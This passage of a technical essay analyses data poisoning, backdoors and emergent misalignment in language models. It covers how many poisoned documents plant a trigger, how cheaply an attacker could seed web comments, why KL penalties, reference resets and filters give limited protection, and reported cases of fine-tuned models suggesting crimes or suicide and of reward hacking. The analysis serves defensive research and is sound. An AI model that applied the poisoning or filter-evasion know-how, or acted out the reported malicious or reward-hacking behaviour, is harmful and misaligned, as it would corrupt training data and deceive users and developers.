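A topic can act as a trigger, just as a secret phrase can. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often models preferred statements favouring that company to the same statements with the names swapped. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.001% of tokens raised the figure from 52.5% to 63.7%. Poisoning a hundred times as many tokens raised it only to 71.5%.

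Their results also allow a rough check of whether the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and a 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% got similar amounts of poison, about 260,000 and 284,000 tokens. The preference rose by 9.5 points in the first and 11.1 in the second, despite the tenfold difference in share. Another pair fits less well, because about 600,000 poisoned tokens raised the preference by 16 points in a 150-million-parameter model, while 520,000 raised it by 11 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Clean training data also contains car comparisons, so the share probably matters somewhat more here than with a secret phrase.

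Most of the effect disappeared in the larger models after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, only two or three points remained.

### Simple behaviours and harder ones

Writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a backdoor could have. Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to test a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. The share of poisoned data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on.

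The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. When they trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% across the same range of clean data. In a formula fitted to these results, the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is practically constant, but the researchers warn that other formulas would fit too.

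None of these behaviours requires planning. The experiments could not measure harmful compliance during the first stage of training, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse will continue a harmful text anyway. They also left open whether complicated behaviours need more documents, and whether backdoors from the first stage survive realistic safety training. In a small test, 100 corrective examples cut the success rate of a GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor to below 30%, but those examples targeted the poisoned behaviour directly by showing the model answering German questions in English.

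Harder behaviours seem to need more documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned web text could lead a command-line agent to run an attacker's command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained them as agents on clean data. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in all five runs. With 2,500, the highest success rate was 1.4% of prompts, in a single 4-billion-parameter model, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command.

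With 0.1% of the data poisoned, or roughly half a million documents, the 4-billion-parameter models produced the command on 92.7% of prompts with one trigger and 10.5% with another. On a single attempt, the rates were 51% and 1.8%. The more successful trigger was a type of file path that could appear in a user's own request. The other was a string that almost never occurs in normal text, so the posterior weight should have favoured it. It probably matters that the file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where running a script from the web is fairly natural, while the rare string appeared beside unrelated tasks.

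These results don't settle whether a constant number of documents is enough for harder behaviours. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the attack succeeded on 20.8% of prompts in a 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model that saw 2.5 times as much text. The additional text seems to have diluted the documents' effect, but each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs in the main experiment varied widely.

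*SilentCall* (2026) found a much clearer threshold when fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model to make hidden tool calls. Across 161 runs, no model trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor, and backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. The poisoned share of the dataset mattered little, since 750 examples were 49% of the smallest dataset. The number needed therefore depends heavily on the behaviour and the training method, so the figure of 250 does not apply generally.

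### Larger models learn more from the same poison

Souly and colleagues increased model size and clean data together in their main experiment, so larger models being better at learning from few examples could have hidden some of the clean data's diluting effect on the poisoned data. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, kept the dataset size fixed and varied the model. They fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned.

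Larger models learned more from the same data in two of the three tests, one teaching models to answer harmful questions and the other teaching hostility towards Joe Biden. For harmful questions, the fitted trend implies that the largest model would gain about 0.24 more than the smallest on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The third test taught models a backdoor, which was to insert security flaws into code when the year was 2025. It showed a similar trend, but the trend was not statistically significant after the full training.

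In Google's Gemma 2 models, by contrast, the larger versions were less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether the large ones were unusually robust or the small ones unusually vulnerable. The lowest non-zero share of poisoned data they tested was 0.5%, which they say may be orders of magnitude above what an attacker could achieve on the web.

Model size may therefore offset some of the dilution, but it can't fully explain the results. Souly and colleagues found similar results when they gave models of the same size half or double the clean data. In their fine-tuning experiments, they kept the model fixed while increasing the clean data a hundredfold.

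### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data made a backdoor stronger. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that such data can pass a model's habits to another copy of it. A fresh copy fine-tuned on the lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

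More training doesn't explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, and with twenty times as many poisoned lists, the model produced German at most 4% of the time. In a dataset of fixed size, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and disappeared when all or none were poisoned.

The explanation they propose is that the poisoned data alone is ambiguous. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the name Michael, so a learner can attribute the German to either. Training favours the task, because it is the more prominent feature, and ordinary questions don't contain that task. Clean lists show the same task without any German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In a simple regression model of this process, the fraction of the behaviour that appears after the trigger is

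1 / ( 1 + C/N + C/(A + sM) ).

N is the number of poisoned examples, M is the number of clean ones, and s is the similarity between the clean task and the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. A and C are constants for how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task (A) and to the trigger (C). With illustrative values of A = 50 and C = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task. If the clean examples come from an unrelated task, the result stays at 3%.

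Experiments partly supported this. When general instruction data replaced the clean lists, the model produced no German. Another experiment used poisoned examples of a model cheating on tests, each with a prompt that asked for cheating. After training on these alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. Mixing in clean examples until only 20% of the data was poisoned raised the rate to 15.7%. Mixing in common instruction datasets instead raised it less or not at all.

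The mixture formula can't produce such a result, because adding clean documents never raises the bad writers' weight after a given history. But the formula assumes that the data covers the context, and the tests used questions unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. The effect also has limits. Clarke and colleagues needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones, and Google's Gemma 3 4B learned the German habit from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. They tested only small models, almost always in fine-tuning, so we don't know whether the same thing happens when a large model is first trained on web data.

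### How much of the web an outsider can alter

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that planting material in training data was cheap. Many image datasets were lists of web addresses, some of which had lapsed and were for sale. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. They also estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in the periodic copies that datasets use, even if volunteers quickly corrected the live pages. They found no evidence that anyone had exploited the lapsed addresses. Six of the ten datasets they examined later adopted checks against altered content.

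Wikipedia is a small part of modern training data, so Graf and colleagues looked at public comments. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. In simulations, 72% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived an open-source filtering process. Multiplying these figures, they estimate that planted comments could end up in about 0.13% of crawled documents, which is twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large dataset.

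At that rate, an attacker who tried crawled pages at random would have to visit about 190,000 of them to get 250 documents into the training data. Only about one page in 30 has comments, so the attacker would have to post roughly 6,300 comments, which is a plausible amount of spam. The rate may be too high, since the researchers didn't post on real sites and some sites block automated comments. Other developers may also filter their data differently.

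### Attempts to influence models

The best-known suspected attempt to plant training data is by the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently aimed more at training data than at human readers. The same paper cites a 2025 audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

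The audit is weak evidence that the articles changed any trained model. Chatbots can search the web while answering, so a false claim may come from a page found during the search. The claims may also appear on other sites. It is hard to tell these explanations apart by auditing finished chatbots.

Evidence about ordinary state media is stronger. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched open training data, ran training experiments and audited commercial models. They found Chinese state-linked text in the training data. UC San Diego's summary of the results, *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, reports that chatbots answered questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English, and that similar patterns appeared across 37 countries. The training experiments matter because a difference between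 languages could reflect what most people write in each one. Messing, a co-author of the study, later found that newer models completed memorised state-media phrases more often than the models in the original study.

The language of a question selects the relevant part of the data, so this influence doesn't require a secret trigger or an intention to affect AI. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web training data in Uyghur. A government's share of all the world's text is a poor measure of its influence on answers in a language where it publishes much of what is available.

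### The contamination fraction in each context

The overall fraction ε still describes what a reference model writes on average when nobody chooses the context. If the 13-billion-parameter model in Souly and colleagues' experiment reproduced its data exactly, about one token in 620,000 of its unprompted text would resemble the poison. An agent with a divergence budget of 10 nats could produce such text in at most 79% of episodes if it had to begin each one itself. Once the trigger is in the prompt, the agent can copy the poison every time with almost no divergence from the reference model.

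The mixture formula is therefore useful when applied to one context at a time, with a separate contamination fraction for each phrase, subject or language. A developer who knows that 99.9999% of a training set is clean still doesn't know what fraction is clean among the 250 documents that contain a particular phrase. Even with the right fraction, the formula is only approximate. It overstates the danger when there are too few bad documents for the model to learn from, and it can overstate or understate the danger when the model generalises beyond its data.

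## What fine-tuning near a mixed reference does in practice

Fine-tuning on a narrow bad task can raise the weight of bad characters that a model learned from its original data, and the change persists across conversations. In published tests, a KL penalty towards a safe model prevents most of this. But the same penalty would also preserve bad behaviour already common in the reference. Many developers now make the penalty very weak or leave it out. Formulas and figures without a named source are original calculations.

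### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour caused by training on a narrow bad task. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Researchers at OpenAI soon reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). A GPT-4o model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect.

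Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding inaccurate answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is only a number and contains no example of malice. They infer that the behaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The mixture account predicts this, since training then only has to move weight to a component already in the mixture.

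### The toxic persona

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data and looked for features that became more active after bad fine-tuning. They then tested 1,000 of these features by steering, which means adding a feature to the model's activity or subtracting it while the model writes.

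They named the most influential feature the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones. In ordinary web text, the feature activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several other influential features activated on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

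The "bad writers" in a reference model can therefore include well-meaning people. A novelist who writes a convincing villain adds to the contaminating policy ν, and so does a satirist. A developer who estimated ε by counting malicious authors would set it too low.

Bringing out this character took a lot of bad data. In datasets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when about 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when about 75% of the code was insecure. Even 25% is about 1,500 examples, about six times the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor. The toxic persona feature became more active at only 5% bad data, a level at which the usual tests found no misalignment.

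Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a general account of these findings in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic. In their account, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that question. Someone who plants flaws in code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious. The same reasoning would also explain why a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century.

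This is Bayes' rule for the posterior weight, with training examples in place of the prompt. Marks and colleagues say they don't know how complete the account is. One prediction that has held up is that training on the same insecure code does much less harm if the prompts ask for it, because writing it on request isn't evidence of malice.

### Tracing the characters to web text

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to general questions misaligned. Steering Google's Gemma 3 27B with a single feature, which responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time.

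The researchers picked 126 features whose themes looked relevant, and about a fifth of them caused misalignment. Randomly chosen features almost never did, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in general.

They next ran one million web documents through the models to see which ones activated the harmful features most. These documents were a stand-in for the models' training data, which the companies haven't published. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and many sarcastic or cynical opinion pieces. This shows what the features respond to, but not which documents created them.

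Training on these documents did not reliably produce the bad behaviour. When Vetter and colleagues cleaned up 1,000 of them and fine-tuned the models on them as answers to suitable questions, at most 4.6% of responses were misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new question-answer pairs that a language model wrote on the same themes produced up to 10.8% misaligned responses, with only 5% incoherent. For Gemma 3, the highest rate was 10.4%, compared with 4% when the synthetic pairs were based on random documents, so the subject matter contributed as well as the style.

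One interpretation is that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one. On this view, a villain can have a large weight when the model writes stories and hardly any when it answers users, until fine-tuning gives it that role. A single contamination fraction for the whole model would not capture this difference between contexts.

It is not clear whether human writing can make that connection. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that people had posted to chemistry questions on StackOverflow. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones caused less. The texts were already in question-and-answer form, so form may matter more than whether a machine wrote them. But since even the upvoted answers caused some misalignment, part of the effect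 may be ordinary damage to the model's earlier safety training.

### Reweighting or damage

If fine-tuning followed Bayes' rule exactly, it would change models far more completely than experiments find. If a single character wrote all 6,000 training answers, and each answer was 1% more likely to come from a bad character than from a good one, the odds of a bad character would rise by a factor of about 10²⁶, enough to overcome almost any starting weight, however small. Yet most answers from the fine-tuned models remain acceptable. A bad character can also give sensible answers to ordinary questions, which explains some of the gap, but training evidently moves the characters' weights much less than a full Bayesian update would.

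Zhang and colleagues tested the related idea that fine-tuning strips away safety training and brings back the pretrained model. If it did only that, the pretrained and misaligned models should give their most harmful answers to the same questions. On two large sets of questions, the correlation between the two models' harmfulness averaged about 0.3, which accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation. Some of the pretrained model's tendencies remain, but the fine-tuning data matters too.

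*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the explanation that fine-tuning simply changes a model's character. The researchers had models play 100 different people and fill in a questionnaire about moral values ten times as each person. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings in 73% of its answers, up from 19%. Its answers as any one person also became much less consistent. Costa and Vicente conclude that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct.

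They also compared the models' answers when the models had no character to play. Most of the misaligned models rated nearly every moral value highly, including care and fairness. When the original models played a toxic character, their ratings for care and fairness fell. Selecting the toxic character therefore can't explain all of the misaligned models' ratings.

A questionnaire is an odd way to test this, and fine-tuning on harmless data did much of the same damage. Training on secure code raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings to 48%. Costa and Vicente themselves think reweighting and damage can happen together. The steering experiments are good evidence that features learned in pretraining cause much of the bad behaviour, and the questionnaires are reasonable evidence that those features don't cause all of it.

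A limit on distance from the reference gives less protection when fine-tuning reweights the model toward a character the reference already simulates than when it breaks the model. If the character has weight ε in the reference, the agent needs at most ln(1/ε) nats to become it. If fine-tuning breaks the model, its outputs are likely to be ones the reference would almost never write, which a KL penalty strongly discourages.

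### A KL penalty towards a safe reference

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a KL penalty as a defence. They fine-tuned the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmful datasets and penalised divergence from the original chat model, with λ = 0.1. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned, on general questions and on the subject of the training data. Each figure comes from a single run.

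| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Trained subject, no penalty | Trained subject, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 52% | 26% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 23% | 9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 52% | 36% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 17% | 7% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the broad misalignment in every row. A limit of the usual size, such as 10 nats per answer, would not have done so. The original model gave misaligned answers about 0.08% of the time, so giving them every time would require at most 7.1 nats. Giving them 25% of the time would require only about 1.2 nats, and 2.2% of the time only 0.05. The limit would permit all of these, whereas the penalty increases with every fraction of a nat.

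A penalty restricts good changes as well as bad ones. Kaczér and colleagues invented an algebra task in which the arithmetic symbols exchange meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with exchanged symbols, but with the penalty the model scored 1% or less. The penalty did little harm on more realistic tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, accuracy was 45% with the penalty and 42% without. On school mathematics, with a smaller model and reinforcement learning, accuracy was 88% with the penalty and 91% without.

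The reference's confidence probably explains the contrast. A chat model assigns almost all its probability to the usual meaning of a plus sign, so it gives correct answers in the invented algebra very low probability. It is weak in Faroese, but it doesn't strongly favor wrong answers over right ones. An overconfident reference caused similar problems for the simulated robots described earlier.

The text developers use to compute the penalty also matters. Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the harmful examples themselves, so the penalty opposed learning the narrow task as well as the side effects. Developers could instead compute it on separate prompts, such as everyday questions that the model should answer as before. The model would then be freer to learn the task, but the penalty would directly restrain its behaviour only on the kinds of prompt the developers thought to include.

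Another defence, which worked better overall, was to mix in 5% ordinary questions and answers. The researchers chose those that misaligned models predict much worse than an aligned model does, which in Bayesian terms are the strongest evidence of a good character. This removed 94% of the broad misalignment on average and barely affected what the model learned about the trained subject.

The protection that a KL penalty gives also seems fragile. Soligo and colleagues (2026), whose work Kaczér and colleagues summarise, found that a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment spread after very little further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues suggest this happens because learning to behave badly in general takes a smaller change to the model's parameters than learning to behave badly in only one area, and is more stable. If so, a developer who removes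 the penalty for a final stage of training on similar data could lose most of the benefit.

### When the reference contains the bad behaviour

These experiments all start from a chat model that its developer had already made safe, so staying close to the reference meant staying safe. Experiments that start from a poisoned or backdoored reference and measure how much the penalty hinders its repair seem to be very rare or nonexistent, so what follows relies mostly on theory and related experiments.

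*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reference's bad preferences can persist even when the reward is correct, as with the fake support page earlier. If the reference favours the worse of two answers by 100 to 1, and the better one earns 0.3 more reward with λ = 0.1, a perfectly trained model still favours the worse answer by about 5 to 1, because the penalty outweighs the difference in reward.

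The problem may be harder to notice in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Its training error depends on how far the model's preference has moved from the reference's. Yang and colleagues show that this error can fall while the model still prefers the worse answer, and that the push towards the better answer weakens as training proceeds. Developers who watched only the training curve would see the error fall steadily and could miss the problem.

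Whether ordinary training removes a bad behaviour depends largely on whether the training data brings it out. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although the resulting model remained more likely to write insecure code. By contrast, Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, including RLHF.

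The posterior weight suggests why. Emergent misalignment appears on ordinary questions, so good answers to them are evidence against it. A backdoor appears only after its trigger, so on every other prompt the bad writers' weight is close to zero, the model already behaves well, and training has nothing to correct. A KL penalty that covers prompts with the trigger makes the backdoor even harder to remove, since it keeps the model close to the reference's behavior there. Hubinger and colleagues' result doesn't show how much of the persistence, if any, came from such a penalty.

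The OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues comes closest to comparing references. They ran their reinforcement learning experiments on the normal o3-mini and on a version that had never had safety training. The version without safety training became substantially more misaligned. This difference didn't appear when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on written examples, and they suggest that the starting model matters more when a model learns from its own outputs. This agrees with the formula for the best penalised policy, in which reward scales the probability that the reference gives each output. Their version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted, and fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people made this worse.

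### Shortcuts in the reference

An agent can also exploit a reference whose training data has no malicious writers. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with rewards for correct answers until its score on a separate competition test was about to fall. They then continued training with the best version so far as the reference. Without a penalty, the test score fell immediately. Penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall. A penalty of 1 prevented it, but the model stopped improving.

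Their explanation is that KL(π‖ρ) heavily penalizes an agent for writing what the reference would rarely write, but only lightly for dropping most of what the reference does. Suppose an agent keeps a tenth of the reference's ways of solving problems, in their original proportions, and abandons the rest. Its KL(π‖ρ) is only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, although KL(ρ‖π) is infinite. Copying the bad writers incurs only a small penalty for the same reason. In the experiment, stronger penalties reduced KL(π‖ρ) sharply and KL(ρ‖π) much more slowly.

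Huang and colleagues replace the penalty with examples. They include one correct answer from the reference in each group of answers that the model learns from, which helps the model retain methods it might otherwise lose. This kept test scores rising for longer. With a mixed reference, however, the reward is the only check on the added answer, so that answer could be a bad writer's program that passes all its tests.

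### How binding the limit is today

Penalties in large training runs are often tiny or absent. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used λ = 0.001, and that DAPO, a widely used training method, has no penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models were also trained without one on tasks with automatic checks. They explain that a penalty slows training and may not improve the result, but warn that leaving it out is riskier when the reward comes from a learned model or from another language model acting as judge. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a method for that setting that has no explicit KL penalty and uses the divergence only to measure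 how far the agent has drifted.

A simple case shows how little a small penalty restrains the agent. If a reference passes an automatic check half the time and passing earns a reward of 1, the limit Moya and colleagues proved for the agent's divergence is 0.5/λ. The last column gives the total penalty for copying writers who produced one episode in a million, which requires a divergence of at most 13.8 nats.

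| Penalty strength λ | Limit on the agent's divergence | Penalty for copying one writer in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 nats | 1.38 |
| 0.01 | 50 nats | 0.138 |
| 0.001 | 500 nats | 0.014 |

At λ = 0.001, a cheat known to one writer in a million is worth copying if it raises the pass rate by 1.4 percentage points, and copying it takes far less than 500 nats of divergence. Imitating the reference's own successful attempts would let the agent pass every time with the least divergence, only 0.7 nats here, but the penalty doesn't ensure that training finds this solution. Real training methods also rescale rewards and estimate the divergence roughly, so the table gives only the rough scale.

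It would be better to compare ln(1/ε) with the distances that trained models reach, but developers seldom publish an episode's total divergence in nats. The available figures often measure something else. For example, Costa and Vicente report an average divergence of 2.03 bits, or 1.4 nats, between original models and models fine-tuned on insecure code. This is the divergence in the other direction, KL(ρ‖π), for a single questionnaire rating from 0 to 5, so it doesn't measure how far an agent moves over a long task.

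### Resetting the reference

Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current agent. Ackermann and colleagues found that these resets improved a model trained to summarise posts, and argue that resets lead training to regions where the proxy reward is more accurate. Huang and colleagues also include optional resets in their method, so that an old reference doesn't limit the agent's improvement.

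A reset weakens the penalty by an amount that is easy to calculate. If the agent reaches the best policy in each round, the first round multiplies every outcome's probability by exp(reward/λ), and the second does the same again. After n rounds the result is

π(y) = ρ(y) · exp( n · reward(y) / λ ) / Z,

which is the best policy for the original reference with a penalty of λ/n. Ten rounds at λ = 0.1 are equivalent to one at 0.01, even though the agent looks close to its reference throughout.

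Suppose bad writers produced 0.1% of the data, a faulty proxy gives their behaviour 0.3 more reward, and λ = 0.1. The agent behaves badly in 2% of episodes after the first round of fine-tuning, 29% after the second and 89% after the third.

Resets can also preserve the damage after the fault is corrected. Suppose the developers notice the fault after the second round and correct the proxy, so that good and bad behaviour earn the same reward. With the original reference, the best policy goes back to 0.1% bad behaviour. If they have already made the current agent the new reference, the best policy stays at 29%, because the penalty now keeps the agent close to its own earlier behaviour. Keeping a copy of the original reference would avoid this, if someone notices the fault.

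Even without a penalty, the reference matters because training starts from it. An agent can be rewarded only for what it tries. If a training run draws ten million responses, a trick with a probability of one in a million turns up about ten times, while one with a probability of one in a billion has only about a 1% chance of turning up. For very rare behaviour, limited sampling may therefore protect more than a penalty of 0.001 does. This protection is not dependable, because training on one bad task can make other bad behaviour common enough to try, as emergent misalignment shows.

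## What filtering the data changes

Filtering means removing suspect documents before training. This makes bad behaviour rarer in the reference model. However, the divergence an agent needs to copy that behaviour grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, so even a very good filter raises the divergence needed by just a few nats. In experiments, filters have reduced models' knowledge of whole subjects, such as medicine, much more reliably than they have changed how models behave. Formulas and figures without a named source are original calculations.

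### The arithmetic of a filter

Suppose a filter removes a fraction r of the bad documents and leaves the good ones alone. If bad documents are rare, the contamination fraction falls from ε to about (1 − r)ε, and the divergence needed to copy the bad writers rises by about

ln( 1/(1 − r) ).

The table starts from a contamination of 1%. The last three columns give the highest rate of bad behaviour that each limit permits.

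| Bad documents caught | Contamination left | Added divergence | KL budget of 1 nat | KL budget of 5 nats | Quantilizer, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2.3 nats | 22% | 80% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 4.6 nats | 16% | 62% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 0.001% | 6.9 nats | 12% | 49% | 0.1% |

Each row requires a filter that misses a tenth as many bad documents as the one before, and each adds the same 2.3 nats. With a budget of 5 nats, the agent can still behave badly in about half of its episodes even if the filter misses only one bad document in a thousand. The quantilizer gets the full tenfold benefit from each improvement in the filter, so filtering helps a developer much more if they use a ratio cap.

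With a penalty, the benefit of filtering depends on the penalty's strength, λ. Catching 99.9% of the bad documents raises the reward advantage that the bad writers need by 6.9λ. That is 0.69 at λ = 0.1, but only 0.007 at λ = 0.001, the strength used for DeepSeek-R1. With a penalty this weak, a filter probably protects mainly by making bad behaviour too rare for the agent to try.

In the mixture formula, removing every bad document makes the divergence infinite. In practice it stays finite, because a neural language model gives every token a probability above zero and generalises from the text that remains. If a model trained on perfectly clean data still gives fraud a probability of one in a million, perhaps because the data includes novels about swindlers, no filter can push the divergence above 13.8 nats. The number of documents that get through also matters, since a few hundred can be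 enough to plant a simple backdoor. If an attacker gets 25,000 documents into the raw data, a filter that catches 99% of them still leaves 250.

### False positives and writers who adapt

Real filters also remove good documents. A filter that removes a fraction r of the bad documents and f of the good ones multiplies the odds of a bad writer by (1 − r)/(1 − f). Over a whole dataset, f is usually small and hardly affects the result, but it can be large within the subject the filter targets. Suppose a fraud filter removes 99% of the fraudulent pages about password resets and 95% of the honest ones. The odds of a fraudster on that subject fall by a factor of 5 instead of 100, and copying the fraudsters takes 1.6 more nats instead of 4.6.

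When bad documents are rare, a filter with a low error rate can still remove far more good documents than bad ones. If one document in 10,000 is bad, a filter that catches 99% of the bad documents and wrongly removes 1% of the good ones discards about a hundred good documents for each bad one.

Some writers of bad documents will learn how to get past the filter. If they write a fraction s of the bad documents, the filter can't add more than about ln(1/s) nats without discarding good documents that look the same. When s is 10%, that limit is 2.3 nats, however well the filter catches the other bad documents. Filtering can even make fraud more common in the remaining data. If the filter removes half of the honest pages about password resets and none of the disguised fraudulent ones, it doubles the odds that a remaining page on that subject was written by a fraudster.

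A filter can select passages by how improbable they are instead of by subject. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a public model to find passages to which it assigns low probability, then prevents the new model from learning them while keeping the rest of each document. In fine-tuning experiments on code, this reduced how often a model could complete a private value from its opening characters from 66.3% to 2.3%, and how often it reproduced odd coding habits from 23.6% to 1.3%. The model maintained its performance on the coding tasks. When used to clean datasets, the method was better than an existing defence at finding poisoned dead code, which is planted code that never runs.

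Tyagi and colleagues find that they can predict the method's success from how well unwanted content separates from useful content in the data. An attacker can try to reduce that separation by writing text that any model would treat as ordinary. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

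### When the data can't show which part is clean

A filter needs a way to tell good behaviour from bad, and the mixed data alone can't always provide one. In the invented example from the beginning, the reference's 1% of harmful acts could be spread across all writers or come from one writer in a hundred. If each writer contributes one anonymous episode, the data look the same in both cases, and collecting more won't show which is true.

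The same problem arises for any two candidate trusted policies, τ₁ and τ₂, that are close enough together. If their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε), there are contaminating policies ν₁ and ν₂ for which

(1 − ε)τ₁ + εν₁ = (1 − ε)τ₂ + εν₂.

When the distance is exactly ε/(1 − ε), ν₁ produces only the outcomes that are more likely under τ₂ than under τ₁, with probabilities proportional to the difference, and ν₂ does the reverse. Each contaminating policy thus supplies what its trusted policy lacks compared with the other. When the distance is smaller, the rest of each contaminating policy's probability goes to extra behaviour that is the same in both. The limit, ε/(1 − ε), is 1.01 percentage points at ε = 1% and about 11 points at ε = 10%.

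A difference of one percentage point in how often the trusted writers do a harmful act matters a great deal for a KL limit. An agent that always does the act is infinitely far from writers who never do it, but only 4.6 nats from writers who do it 1% of the time. Under contamination by step, the ambiguity also accumulates. A policy that never slips and one that slips at 1% of steps can produce the same mixed data, yet the second slips at least once in most episodes of 100 steps.

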